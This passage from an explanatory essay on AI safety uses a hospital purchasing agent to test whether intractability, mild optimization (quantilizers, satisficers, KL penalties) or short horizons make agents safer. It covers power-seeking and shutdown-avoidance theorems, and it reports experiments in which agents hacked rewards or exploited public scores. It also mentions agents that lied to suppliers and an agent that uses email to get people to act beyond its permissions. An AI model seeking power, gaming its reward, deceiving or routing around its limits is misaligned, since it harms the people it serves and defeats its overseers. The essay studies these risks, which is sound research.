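That reply is persuasive for anyone who gives some independent weight to the time and effort saved. It is less persuasive for a strict consequentialist who thinks the long run matters most, because the effort saved is a short-run benefit, and the unknown difference between the two methods' long-run effects could be far larger. Thorstad and Mogensen make a good case that deciding by a heuristic is reasonable, but they haven't shown that it makes the distant future better.

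### Recognizing the exceptions

Any procedure that allows exceptions also needs a way to spot them. Agrawal and Danks reply that people learn to easily recognize exceptions, as chess players learn when to give up control of the center to force checkmate. They accept that deciding whether to investigate must also be easy, but they leave open how people make that decision.

Chess players learn to recognize exceptions to a maxim because they soon find out whether they won. A buyer will find this harder if exceptions are rare. Suppose the maxim against switching suppliers is wrong in one case in 1,000. The buyer notices 90 percent of these exceptions but also mistakes 5 percent of ordinary cases for exceptions. In 1,000 cases, it will suspect about 51 exceptions, of which only 0.9 on average will be real. If it switched suppliers on every suspicion, it would be wrong more than 50 times for each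 time it was right.

The buyer would do better to treat a suspicion as a reason to investigate. If each investigation costs $1,000 and always gives the right answer, the policy pays for itself when a real exception is worth more than about $56,500. But no investigation can determine whether an exception is real if that depends on effects nobody can estimate. The buyer also never finds out whether it was right, so it can't learn to recognize such exceptions from experience.

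## If no agent can maximize expected value, is there anything to forbid?

Suppose a hospital's contract with an AI developer forbids the buying agent to maximize expected value over all the consequences of its orders. The developer could sign without changing anything, because no known method can do that calculation, so the ban seems to have no effect. A ban on something agents can do short of the maximum could still restrict them, just as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour restricts drivers even though no car can reach the speed of light. It therefore matters what agents can do short of the maximum.

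### The case that maximizers cannot exist

The online essay *Mechanistic Utility Maximisers are Infeasible* takes the objection furthest, arguing that the laws of physics don't seem to permit a computer that could work out the best actions for any non-trivial real-world goal within the lifetime of the universe. Real agents, including AlphaZero and today's language-model agents, rely mostly on learned heuristics, with some planning and search on particular tasks.

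The author admits to relying mostly on intuitions about exponential growth, which the hardness theorems support but don't prove. The author is also unsure whether mixtures of heuristics and search, as they improve, come closer to maximizing some simple utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world).

That second doubt matters more for safety. Suppose one AI buyer achieves 60 percent of the savings possible in principle and its successor achieves 90 percent. A ban on achieving 100 percent affects neither, but the successor may already do most of the damage that a single-minded pursuit of savings could do.

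A related essay, *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, argues against expecting such convergence, on the grounds that neither humans nor other animals pursue goals as consistently as an ideal maximizer would, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce agents that do. Naudé finds some reassurance in the limits of expected utility theory, which he argues restricts AI to "small worlds", narrow applications in which worries about AI's goals may lose some urgency. But this restricts only agents that apply the theory exactly. Agents that finish week-long software tasks don't, and their work is not confined to small worlds.

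### Will agents become consistent to avoid losing money?

One argument for expecting convergence starts with a trick called a money pump. Suppose a hospital's AI buyer prefers supplier B's gloves to A's, C's to B's, and A's to C's, and will pay $100 for each switch. If the hospital starts with A's gloves, a broker can sell the AI three switches that leave the hospital with A's gloves again and $300 less. The broker can repeat this, and fifty rounds would cost the hospital $15,000.

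Mathematicians have proved that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
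- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50 percent chance of A to a 50 percent chance of B when the other 50 percent brings the same thing either way. The same goes for any other probability between 0 and 1.

The argument is that an agent that violates any of these conditions is vulnerable to a money pump, that developers will train such weaknesses out of capable agents, and that these agents will therefore behave like maximizers. The argument does not depend on what the agent calculates internally, so showing that explicit maximization is infeasible is not enough to refute it.

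Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a fault in every step. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay the same penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some disaster, a 0.1 percent risk, or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

Capable agents may also remain exploitable. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular. Companies with boards like this survive fierce competition. Circular preferences harm an agent only if someone knows about them and can exploit them. A dishonest broker has easier methods, such as lying about the quality of the goods, which would work just as well on a buyer with consistent preferences. Developers might therefore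 do better to teach the agent to detect fraud.

The argument's remaining fault is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. The buyer that goes around in a circle might simply value B's gloves most on Tuesday, C's on Wednesday and A's on Thursday. The argument therefore can't be used to predict anything without independent evidence about which utility functions an agent is likely to have. The proposed ban has the same problem. Forbidding agents to act as if they maximized some utility function would rule out all behavior, and forbidding them to compute the global maximum would have no effect because none of them can do it.

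Bales still accepts a weaker conclusion, that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push agents closer to maximization, especially in situations they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them.

### The price of consistency

Intractability is another reason to doubt that agents will become fully consistent. A buyer with 30 yes-or-no decisions about contracts has about a billion possible combinations, which form about 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs. To rule out circular preferences, an auditor would have to check nearly all the pairs, since one reversed preference can create a circle. At a billion comparisons a second, that would take about 18 years.

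The agent can avoid circles by giving every combination a fixed score, because a ranking by score can't be circular. But it must still find the combination with the highest score, which may be intractable. Bales discusses an argument that even acting as if one maximized is intractable, since an agent that always did so would have solved the intractable problem. He replies that an agent could still approximate such behavior, or achieve it by using a coarser description of the world.

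*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows how much performance an agent may have to give up for consistency. The following hospital example is adapted from a construction in its proof. A hospital has 100 departments, and there are 102 equally likely emergencies. Each department chooses one emergency reserve. It can choose a special reserve, which helps in one emergency that no other department's reserve covers, or a common reserve, which helps in the same two emergencies whichever department chooses it. When n reserves help, their value to the hospital is √n, so each additional one adds less.

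If the agent makes each department's choice separately, it always picks the common reserve, because that reserve is useful in two emergencies instead of one. The hospital then has 100 useful reserves in two emergencies and none in the other 100, for an expected value of 2 × 10 ÷ 102, or about 0.20. If the agent instead goes through the departments in order and takes its earlier choices into account, it picks one common reserve and then 99 special ones, for an expected value of 101 ÷ 102, or about 0.99. With 10,000 departments and 10,002 emergencies, choosing separately achieves only 2 percent of the expected value of choosing in order.

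Both methods are fast. Choosing separately satisfies all four conditions, but it maximizes the expected number of useful reserves, which is not what the hospital wants. Choosing in order guarantees at least half of the best possible value for objectives of this kind, but it violates the conditions. Camara proves that for many objectives, no fast method can both satisfy the conditions and guarantee a fixed share of the best value, however small, as the number of decisions grows.

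The proof assumes that NP-complete problems stay hard even for a program that gets a short list of hints for each input size, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Another of Camara's theorems relied on a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and lost its support in October 2026.

Training an agent to perform well may therefore make it less consistent. But inconsistency is no reason to think the agent is harmless, because in the example the inconsistent method achieved five times as much as the consistent one.

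### Good enough to win

An agent in a conflict only has to plan better than its opponents. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 percent, and one rated 800 points above about 99 percent, even though both players may be far from perfect. Similarly, if two hospitals want the last shipment of saline, the one whose agent calls the supplier an hour earlier may get it, even if neither agent can plan a month ahead.

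Chess also suggests how an agent can pursue distant goals when it cannot calculate how to reach them. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The count ignores nearly everything about a position, but extra pieces help in most of the ways a game can continue. Money, access and options can likewise help an AI agent in many possible futures, so an AI buyer might prefer to have more cash, more accounts it can use and more contracts it can cancel.

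An agent with perfect foresight would collect only the resources its plan required, but one with limited foresight doesn't know what it will need, so it has a reason to collect more. The intractability of planning can therefore make power more attractive to an agent instead of keeping the agent from seeking it.

AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of further goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that many of the proposed examples are forms of power-seeking. Even self-preservation counts, since an agent that no longer exists has no power.

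### From optimal policies to ordinary ones

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorem on this subject. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each goal gives every final state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one final state, such as being switched off, gets 1/2 on average. One that can choose between two gets 2/3, and one that can choose among nine gets 9/10.

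The theorem works by counting goals. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Immediate death is optimal in two of them, and survival is optimal in the other four. With 100 possible endings, immediate death would be optimal for only 1 percent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions likewise make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

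Their results depend on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the full state.
- The agent follows an exactly optimal policy.
- The environment has a certain symmetry, so that the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.
- "Most" gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the same rewards among the states.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time.

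No real agent satisfies the first two. The fourth is also doubtful, since engineers try to choose good rewards and don't shuffle them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Gaining power isn't always the best move either. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a junction that leads to three final states or to another that leads to only two of the three. The first gives it more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But the first is a detour if the agent's goal is one of the two states that both junctions lead to, so the second is the better choice two times out of three.

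In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They ask only whether a decision method is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads Pac-Man to die can be rearranged into n settings that lead him to survive, and no two deadly settings share any of these. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

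The theorem applies even to very crude methods. If the setting is a number from 1 to 6 and Pac-Man dies only on a 1, five of the six settings lead to survival. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that walks into the ghost whatever its settings. Since it covers a method as simple as reading a number, it can't establish that an agent wants power. It is only about how many settings lead to outcomes that require the agent to stay alive or keep its options open.

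The connection between retargetability and capability is more worrying. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 2015 algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards for collecting items could send it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more of the game. If the designers swap the reward for a key in the first room with the reward for a sword several rooms away, an algorithm that can reach both will get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful training method must be able to teach many different tasks. If so, the tendency could appear in agents that are far from optimal.

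An agent's power also depends on which actions it can find. Turner and colleagues imagine a choice between two branches. One leads to two final states that are easy to reach. The other leads to three, but reaching two of those requires finding the one correct action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An optimal agent would have more power on the second branch, but any agent that could exist would have more on the first. A limited agent should therefore seek resources it knows how to use, and each improvement in its planning adds to the power it already has.

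*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that none of this shows what agents will do. Power may increase the chance of achieving a goal, but agents have several goals and don't always sacrifice the others to pursue one. The hospital's buyer might save more money by controlling the whole budget, yet decline to take control because it also cares about following its managers' instructions. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI agents care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to gain power.

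The objection is right that usefulness alone doesn't establish a motive. But it is less reassuring about agents whose other goals are weak or missing, which may describe the vending-machine agents that lied to suppliers.

### When a short plan is as easy as a rule

Another objection to a ban is that rules and plans are hard to tell apart in capable agents. "Choose the action with the highest expected value" is itself a rule, and someone who follows rules of thumb because their predictions are poor is reasoning about consequences. A plan that looks elaborate to a person may also be trivial for a machine. An agent that can carry out 100-step plans would handle a five-step plan as easily as people apply a simple heuristic.

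This is correct about the time planning takes. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans. A person who judged one every minute without a break would need more than two months, while a computer that judged a million a second would need a tenth of a second. A requirement that agents use only "simple" methods would therefore permit longer plans as computers improved. The permitted length would grow slowly for an agent that checks every plan, since a computer a million times faster adds only six steps. It could grow much faster for an agent that learns good estimates and can skip most plans.

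Rules and plans differ in how much computation they need and also in how they respond to predictions. The rule about keeping ten days' stock of emergency drugs stays the same even when the agent predicts that breaking it would save money, whereas a five-step plan changes with the prediction, however little computation it takes. Greater capability makes hard methods easier, but it doesn't remove the difference between methods that respond to predicted consequences and methods that don't. Designers who want an agent to follow rules therefore have to specify what it may not reconsider, as well as how much it may calculate.

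### Limits that a real agent could break

A restriction is meaningful if it would change the behavior of some agent that engineers could build. For example, the developer of the hospital's buyer could limit its search by having it pick from 20 ordinary purchasing plans instead of searching a million for the one with the highest estimated value. Neither version finds the true optimum, but the two may buy very different things.

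The developer could also restrict the horizon, for example by training the buyer only on how well each order meets this month's needs. Training would then not reward the buyer for a deal that pays off in three years, even if it could find one.

Or the developer could restrict the agent's permitted actions. The buyer might be able to order only from approved suppliers, for up to $50,000 at a time, with no access to the hospital's other accounts. Within those limits its search could be unrestricted, like a chess program's search among legal moves. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if changing its settings can redirect its actions but not the final outcomes. How much this protects against harm depends largely on how narrow the permitted actions are. Unlike a chess program, which can only submit a move, a buyer that can send email can ask a person to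 do almost anything it isn't allowed to do itself.

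## Does optimizing less hard make an agent safer?

An agent buying for a hospital will usually find a better purchasing plan if it searches through a million plans than if it chooses among 20, but it is also more likely to pick a plan whose value it badly overestimates. Several proposals for safer agents therefore limit how hard the agent searches, or let it stop before it finds the highest-scoring plan.

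### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent chooses among equally good options, and its estimate of each option's value has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which probably has a large positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In their example of three options, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate rises to about 2.5 with 100 options and 4.9 with a million. It is smaller when the options' true values lie further apart, as a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler confirms.

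An agent can correct for the curse by shrinking each estimate toward the average of all the options, much as the hospital could with its suppliers' delivery records. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a method of this kind. If the true values have standard deviation σ and the errors have standard deviation τ, the agent should multiply each estimate's distance from the average by

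σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose the hospital's possible plans save nothing on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the buyer's errors have a standard deviation of $20,000. The factor is then 0.2. The best-looking of 20 plans has an estimated saving of about $42,000 and really saves about $8,000. The best-looking of a million has an estimated saving of about $109,000 and really saves about $22,000. The larger search falls further short of its estimate, but it still saves the hospital more money. Shrinking the estimates doesn't change which plan the buyer chooses, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. It can change the choice if the buyer knows that some estimates are less reliable than others.

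The optimizer's curse alone is therefore not a reason to search less, though it does mean we should expect less from the winning plan. Searching harder does harm only if the errors are worse than moderate random noise.

### When a harder search does harm

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good once people aim for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms, which tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. The regressional form is the optimizer's curse. In the causal form, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Reliable suppliers may answer email quickly, but paying suppliers to answer quickly won't make them reliable. The extremal form appears when the search leaves the range where the measure worked. A fairly low price may come from an efficient factory, while the lowest price may come from one that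 skips safety tests. In the adversarial form, somebody manipulates the measure, as a supplier might after learning how the buyer scores bids.

Best-of-n sampling is a convenient way to study these effects because a single number, n, sets how hard the system searches. A language model writes n answers, a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, the average true value of the chosen answer only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. In practice, it often rises and then falls.

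Suppose 99 percent of purchasing plans have a true value equal to their score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.99. The other 1 percent score above 0.99 because they exploit something the score leaves out, and their true value is −1.

| Plans sampled | Average score of the chosen plan | Chance of choosing a bad plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 6% | 0.74 |
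| 100 | 0.99 | 63% | −0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | Over 99.9% | −1.00 |

The score improves at every stage, so a developer watching only the score would see no reason to stop. Sampling six plans is best in this example, but calculating that requires knowing how many plans are bad and how bad they are.

### Picking at random from the top

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that gives a guarantee without this knowledge. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted source of ordinary behavior, such as the decisions of experienced human buyers. It ranks the actions from this source by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, the quantilizer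 imitates the buyers. As q approaches 0, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that any of them might take.

Let P(a) be the probability that an ordinary buyer takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Keeping only the top fraction q of the probability and scaling it up to a total of 1 multiplies each surviving action's probability by 1/q. Every other action's probability falls, most of them to zero. So for every action,

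Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one the designers never thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behavior

Suppose ordinary buyers cause a disaster in one decision per million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster in at most one decision per 10,000, however wrong its estimates are. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of a disaster is at most 10 percent. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A maximizer with a faulty idea of a good apple might go straight to the rotten one.

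The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behavior is. *When to use quantilization* argues that any failures designers forget to penalize should not be ones the human teachers often commit themselves. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is among humans, so if 2 percent of human buyers' orders go to factories that skip safety tests, the quantilizer could place all its orders with them. Human buyers' habit of choosing the lowest bidder, which may contribute to drug shortages, would also carry over to the quantilizer.

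Quantilizing each action separately also gives weaker protection against harm that takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular orders in a row, and a human buyer places each with probability 1/1,000. The human causes the disaster once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks each order separately from the top 1 percent could place each of the three with probability 1/10, and so cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. If it instead picked a whole three-order plan from the top 1 percent of plans, it would cause the disaster at most once in 10 million attempts. But *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* points out that quantilizing over complete policies in the obvious way soon becomes intractable, so the stronger guarantee faces the same computational obstacle as optimal planning.

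A quantilizer may also seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilization among the retargetable decision methods, which favor outcomes that keep options open under most settings. But the 1/q limit still applies, so a quantilizer will rarely seize control of the hospital's budget if human buyers almost never do.

### Mild by accident

Best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee if the samples come from trusted behavior. The agent can choose a disastrous action only if at least one of its n samples is disastrous. If each sample is disastrous with probability p, the chance that at least one is disastrous is at most n × p. If p is one in a million, an agent that takes the best of 100 samples has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with each decision, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

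An agent that can draw only 100 samples is therefore mild only because its computing power is limited, and it loses this protection as its computer gets faster. With a million samples, the upper limit on the probability that it chooses the disastrous action rises to 1. If that action has the highest score, the agent will choose it about 63 percent of the time. None of the hardness theorems prevents this, because the agent only has to draw more samples and compare them.

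A developer can keep the protection when more computation is available by fixing in advance the fraction of plans to choose from. The buyer could draw 10,000 plans and pick one at random from the best 100, or draw a billion and pick one from the best 10 million. The limit is 100 × p in both cases, and the extra samples only locate the top 1 percent more accurately.

In the earlier example, the best of a million plans had true savings of $22,000, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would save about $12,000 on average. Competing hospitals, or the hospital's own managers, would be tempted to lower q. A quantilizer also can't invent a purchasing strategy that no human buyer would ever try, and such inventions are one of the things people want from a very capable agent.

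### The satisficer's loophole

Satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed as a way to save effort, looks like a simpler safeguard, but it may fail if the agent can modify itself. A buyer that only has to save $10,000 has no evident reason to take over the budget. However, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a self-modifying satisficer could reach its target by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer will achieve at least as much. This may even be the easier route if the target requires a complicated strategy and the modification is simple.

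A commenter on the essay described a game show with paperclips as prizes. The agent is a satisficer that accepts any option with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. The satisficer would take the 9, so its expected winnings before the toss are 8.5, below its target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises the expected winnings to 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss or committing in advance to act like one.

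The conclusion depends on what has to be "good enough." This agent wants its *expected* number of paperclips to be at least 9, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. A different design counts only the first nine paperclips and maximizes the expected value of that count. It would reject that gamble, but it is already a maximizer, and could keep spending resources to raise its chance of having nine from 99 percent to 99.999 percent.

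In most situations the argument shows only that a satisficer may build or become a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. If signing one good contract also meets the target, the agent is indifferent between signing it and creating a maximizer, and what it does depends on which acceptable option it finds first. A developer who relies on satisficing for safety therefore also has to control which option the agent chooses. Otherwise, the buyer could save its $10,000 by hiring an automated service that cuts the hospital's costs without limit.

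### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have tried to fill this gap with agents that never try to maximize a measure of how the world turns out. Each agent's goal is an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable results. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

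*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* covers the simplest case, in which the agent makes one expected value equal a target. Suppose the hospital's buyer could save between $0 and $20,000 on average over the year, depending on its policy, and its target is $10,000. After the first order, prices are equally likely to fall or rise. The range of possible average savings becomes $0 to $30,000 if they fall and $0 to $10,000 if they rise. The original target was halfway along the original range, so the agent now aims for the middle of the new one, which is $15,000 if prices fell and $5,000 if they rose, and its expected savings across the two outcomes are still $10,000.

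The agent can also choose how to reach its target. If the action that looks safest would save $6,000 and a more aggressive one would save $16,000, it can take the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, for an expected saving of $10,000. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for what looks safe, such as staying close to the behavior of people doing similar tasks or avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They recommend combining such criteria and choosing partly at random, because an agent that maximized a safety score could exploit errors in that score too.

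The method still requires the agent to plan. To find the range of possible savings, the buyer must work out which policies would give the lowest and the highest. The method's running time grows in proportion to the number of combinations of state, action and next state, which is manageable for a small table but not for a storeroom with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. The guarantee also assumes that the agent sees the full state, knows all the probabilities and never returns to a state it has left. It covers only average savings, so an agent could meet a $10,000 target by gambling between $0 and $20,000 unless its designers also penalized variation.

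Heitzig's group assumes that engineers would write the decision algorithm by hand, which rules out an agent that consists of one large neural network. Most current language-model agents make their decisions in such a network. The group also leaves open how to stop its agent from getting others to maximize for it, a problem that satisficers also have. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes the work as exploratory, with no clear conclusions.

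### When a few errors are enormous

AI companies already use a form of mild optimization. When they train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ Q(a) · ln[Q(a) / P(a)]

Here P is the original behavior, Q is the new behavior, and the unit is the nat. This penalty applies to an average, unlike a quantilizer's limit, so a few actions can become far more likely as long as they remain rare.

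Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty on KL divergence from the original policy can fail entirely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose that under the original policy, the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². A new policy might raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100. This adds about 20 to the average score but only about 0.08 nats of divergence. Raising the probability of errors above a million from one in 10¹² to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 to the score, but only about 0.00015 nats. With larger and larger errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence approaches zero, even if the whole gain comes from errors.

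Light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, don't allow this, because extreme errors are so rare that making them common would require too much divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value achieved rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

A quantilizer is safer in the heavy-tailed case, because with q = 0.01 it can't raise the probability of an outcome from one in a million to more than one in 10,000. But it may not be useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random from all the options whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and some further conditions hold, the average true value of its choices falls back to that of ordinary behavior as the threshold rises, because the highest scores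 come almost entirely from errors.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. They used an automated search to find text with unusually high scores, then calculated that a model giving the highest-scoring text in 1 percent of its answers would gain less than 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. This makes the extreme version of the problem unlikely for those models, although the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text. The result doesn't rule out ordinary harm from optimization, because errors and true value are probably not independent in practice. A bounded reward would prevent the catastrophe, but it could also teach an agent to ignore real extremes, such as the losses in a market crash.

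### Staying close to an imitation

Designers seldom have a complete description of trusted behavior and usually have only a model trained to imitate it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent kept close to such a model may still behave differently from the people the model imitates.

The argument concerns an idealized imitator that predicts behavior using every computable explanation of what it has seen, with more weight on simpler ones. In a new situation, it is uncertain what people would do, so it must assign some probability to simple behavior that no person would choose, including "from now on, do whatever gets the most reward". If that probability is one in 1,000, an agent that switches to this behavior adds about 6.9 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. After the switch, the imitator predicts that the agent will continue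 this way, so further steps add almost none. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral, a language model from 2023. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and provided the imitation of ordinary behavior. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over each conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words).

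With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short silent turns let the agent collect that reward many times. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, when the agent switched to silence. With 10 nats, it moved partway to the same behavior. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the original model higher than the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent of the time and higher than the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent. When the conversation was longer but the limit stayed the same, silent turns were about as common with 10 nats and more common with 20.

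Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher answers everything with silence in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from their imitation. The result is annoying rather than dangerous. It confirms only part of the theory, because the high reward for silence wasn't what made silence simple. Quantilizers have the same weakness when their base is an imitation. If the imitator assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to an order that no human buyer would place, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could place it one time in ten.

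The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set contains the correct model, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people, and never does anything they would never do. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. The restricted agent might also ask for help often, and might never use methods far beyond those of the people it imitates.

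### What experiments since 2025 have changed

Newer experiments give evidence that the basic mechanism occurs in practice. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the true value, and used them to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In many runs, as the number of answers grew, the true value of the chosen answer rose and then fell. In a more artificial test, they made the score misleading only for the top 5 percent of answers. Choosing at random, with more weight on higher scores, then gave about 10 percent more true value than always taking the highest-scoring of 50 or more answers.

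The right amount of randomness varied by case, and the method for finding it needs a sample of answers whose true value is known. That is practical if a slow but reliable judge can grade a few thousand answers. It doesn't help with harms that the judge also misses or that appear only years after a contract. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best policy was not to optimize for it at all.

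Programming agents show a similar pattern. In a 2026 study of code optimization on KernelBench and ALE-Bench, agents repeatedly improved programs using a public score, while the researchers kept a second score private. Agents exploited flaws in the public score more as the optimization went on, and the gap between the two scores widened. Having agents review their own work helped in a narrow range of cases on KernelBench but did not help consistently on ALE-Bench. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used small simulated worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training on the reward reliably raised it, but safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

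These results support limiting optimization when the measure is unreliable, but they don't establish that the benefit outweighs the loss in planning ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that it won't, because a uniform limit weakens an agent's planning on every task, including the many where its measure is sound. There is also no standard way to build a quantilizer, the most thoroughly analyzed alternative. In the comments on a post about risk-averse AI in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one reply calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilizers to agents with faulty reward signals but left open how such an agent could set its own threshold.

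The experiments also measure average quality, but a quantilizer is mainly meant to limit rare disasters. To be 95 percent confident that human buyers cause a disaster in fewer than one decision per million, the hospital would need records of about three million decisions without a disaster. It would then have to assume that its AI's market is like the one in the records.

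## Does a short planning horizon make an agent safer?

Designers can limit how far ahead an agent looks as well as how hard it searches. An agent that buys supplies for a hospital and cares only about today's order has no reason to make itself hard to replace next year. AI researchers call such an agent myopic, but they use the word for several different limits, and an agent can have one without the others.

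### Four meanings of "myopic"

An agent that uses bounded lookahead, searching only a few steps ahead, can still pursue a goal years away if the value it assigns to the states where its search stops reflects expected results over the following years. Similarly, AlphaZero pursues a win in a long game by searching a limited number of moves ahead and estimating the game's outcome from the positions it reaches.

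An agent may instead discount the future heavily. Such a buyer could simulate five years of trading but give each month half the weight of the one before. Savings a year away would count for 1/4,096 of their face value, but distant rewards would still matter if they were large enough. The buyer would give up $1,000 today for a scheme that brought in $5 million in twelve months.

Short training episodes are another limit. An episode is the stretch of activity scored as a unit during training. If each episode lasts a month, the buyer gets no training reward for what happens afterward, but it can still accept a loss on the 1st to make a larger gain on the 30th.

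An agent with the shortest possible planning horizon cares only about the present step, which means its discount factor is zero. Even a purchasing agent like this might run long simulations if its score for today's order depended on someone's forecast for next year.

Any of these limits may apply to the training but not to the agent it produces. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which scores each step by itself, from myopic cognition, in which the agent's reasoning ignores later effects. It warns that myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic cognition.

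### Crediting each step by itself

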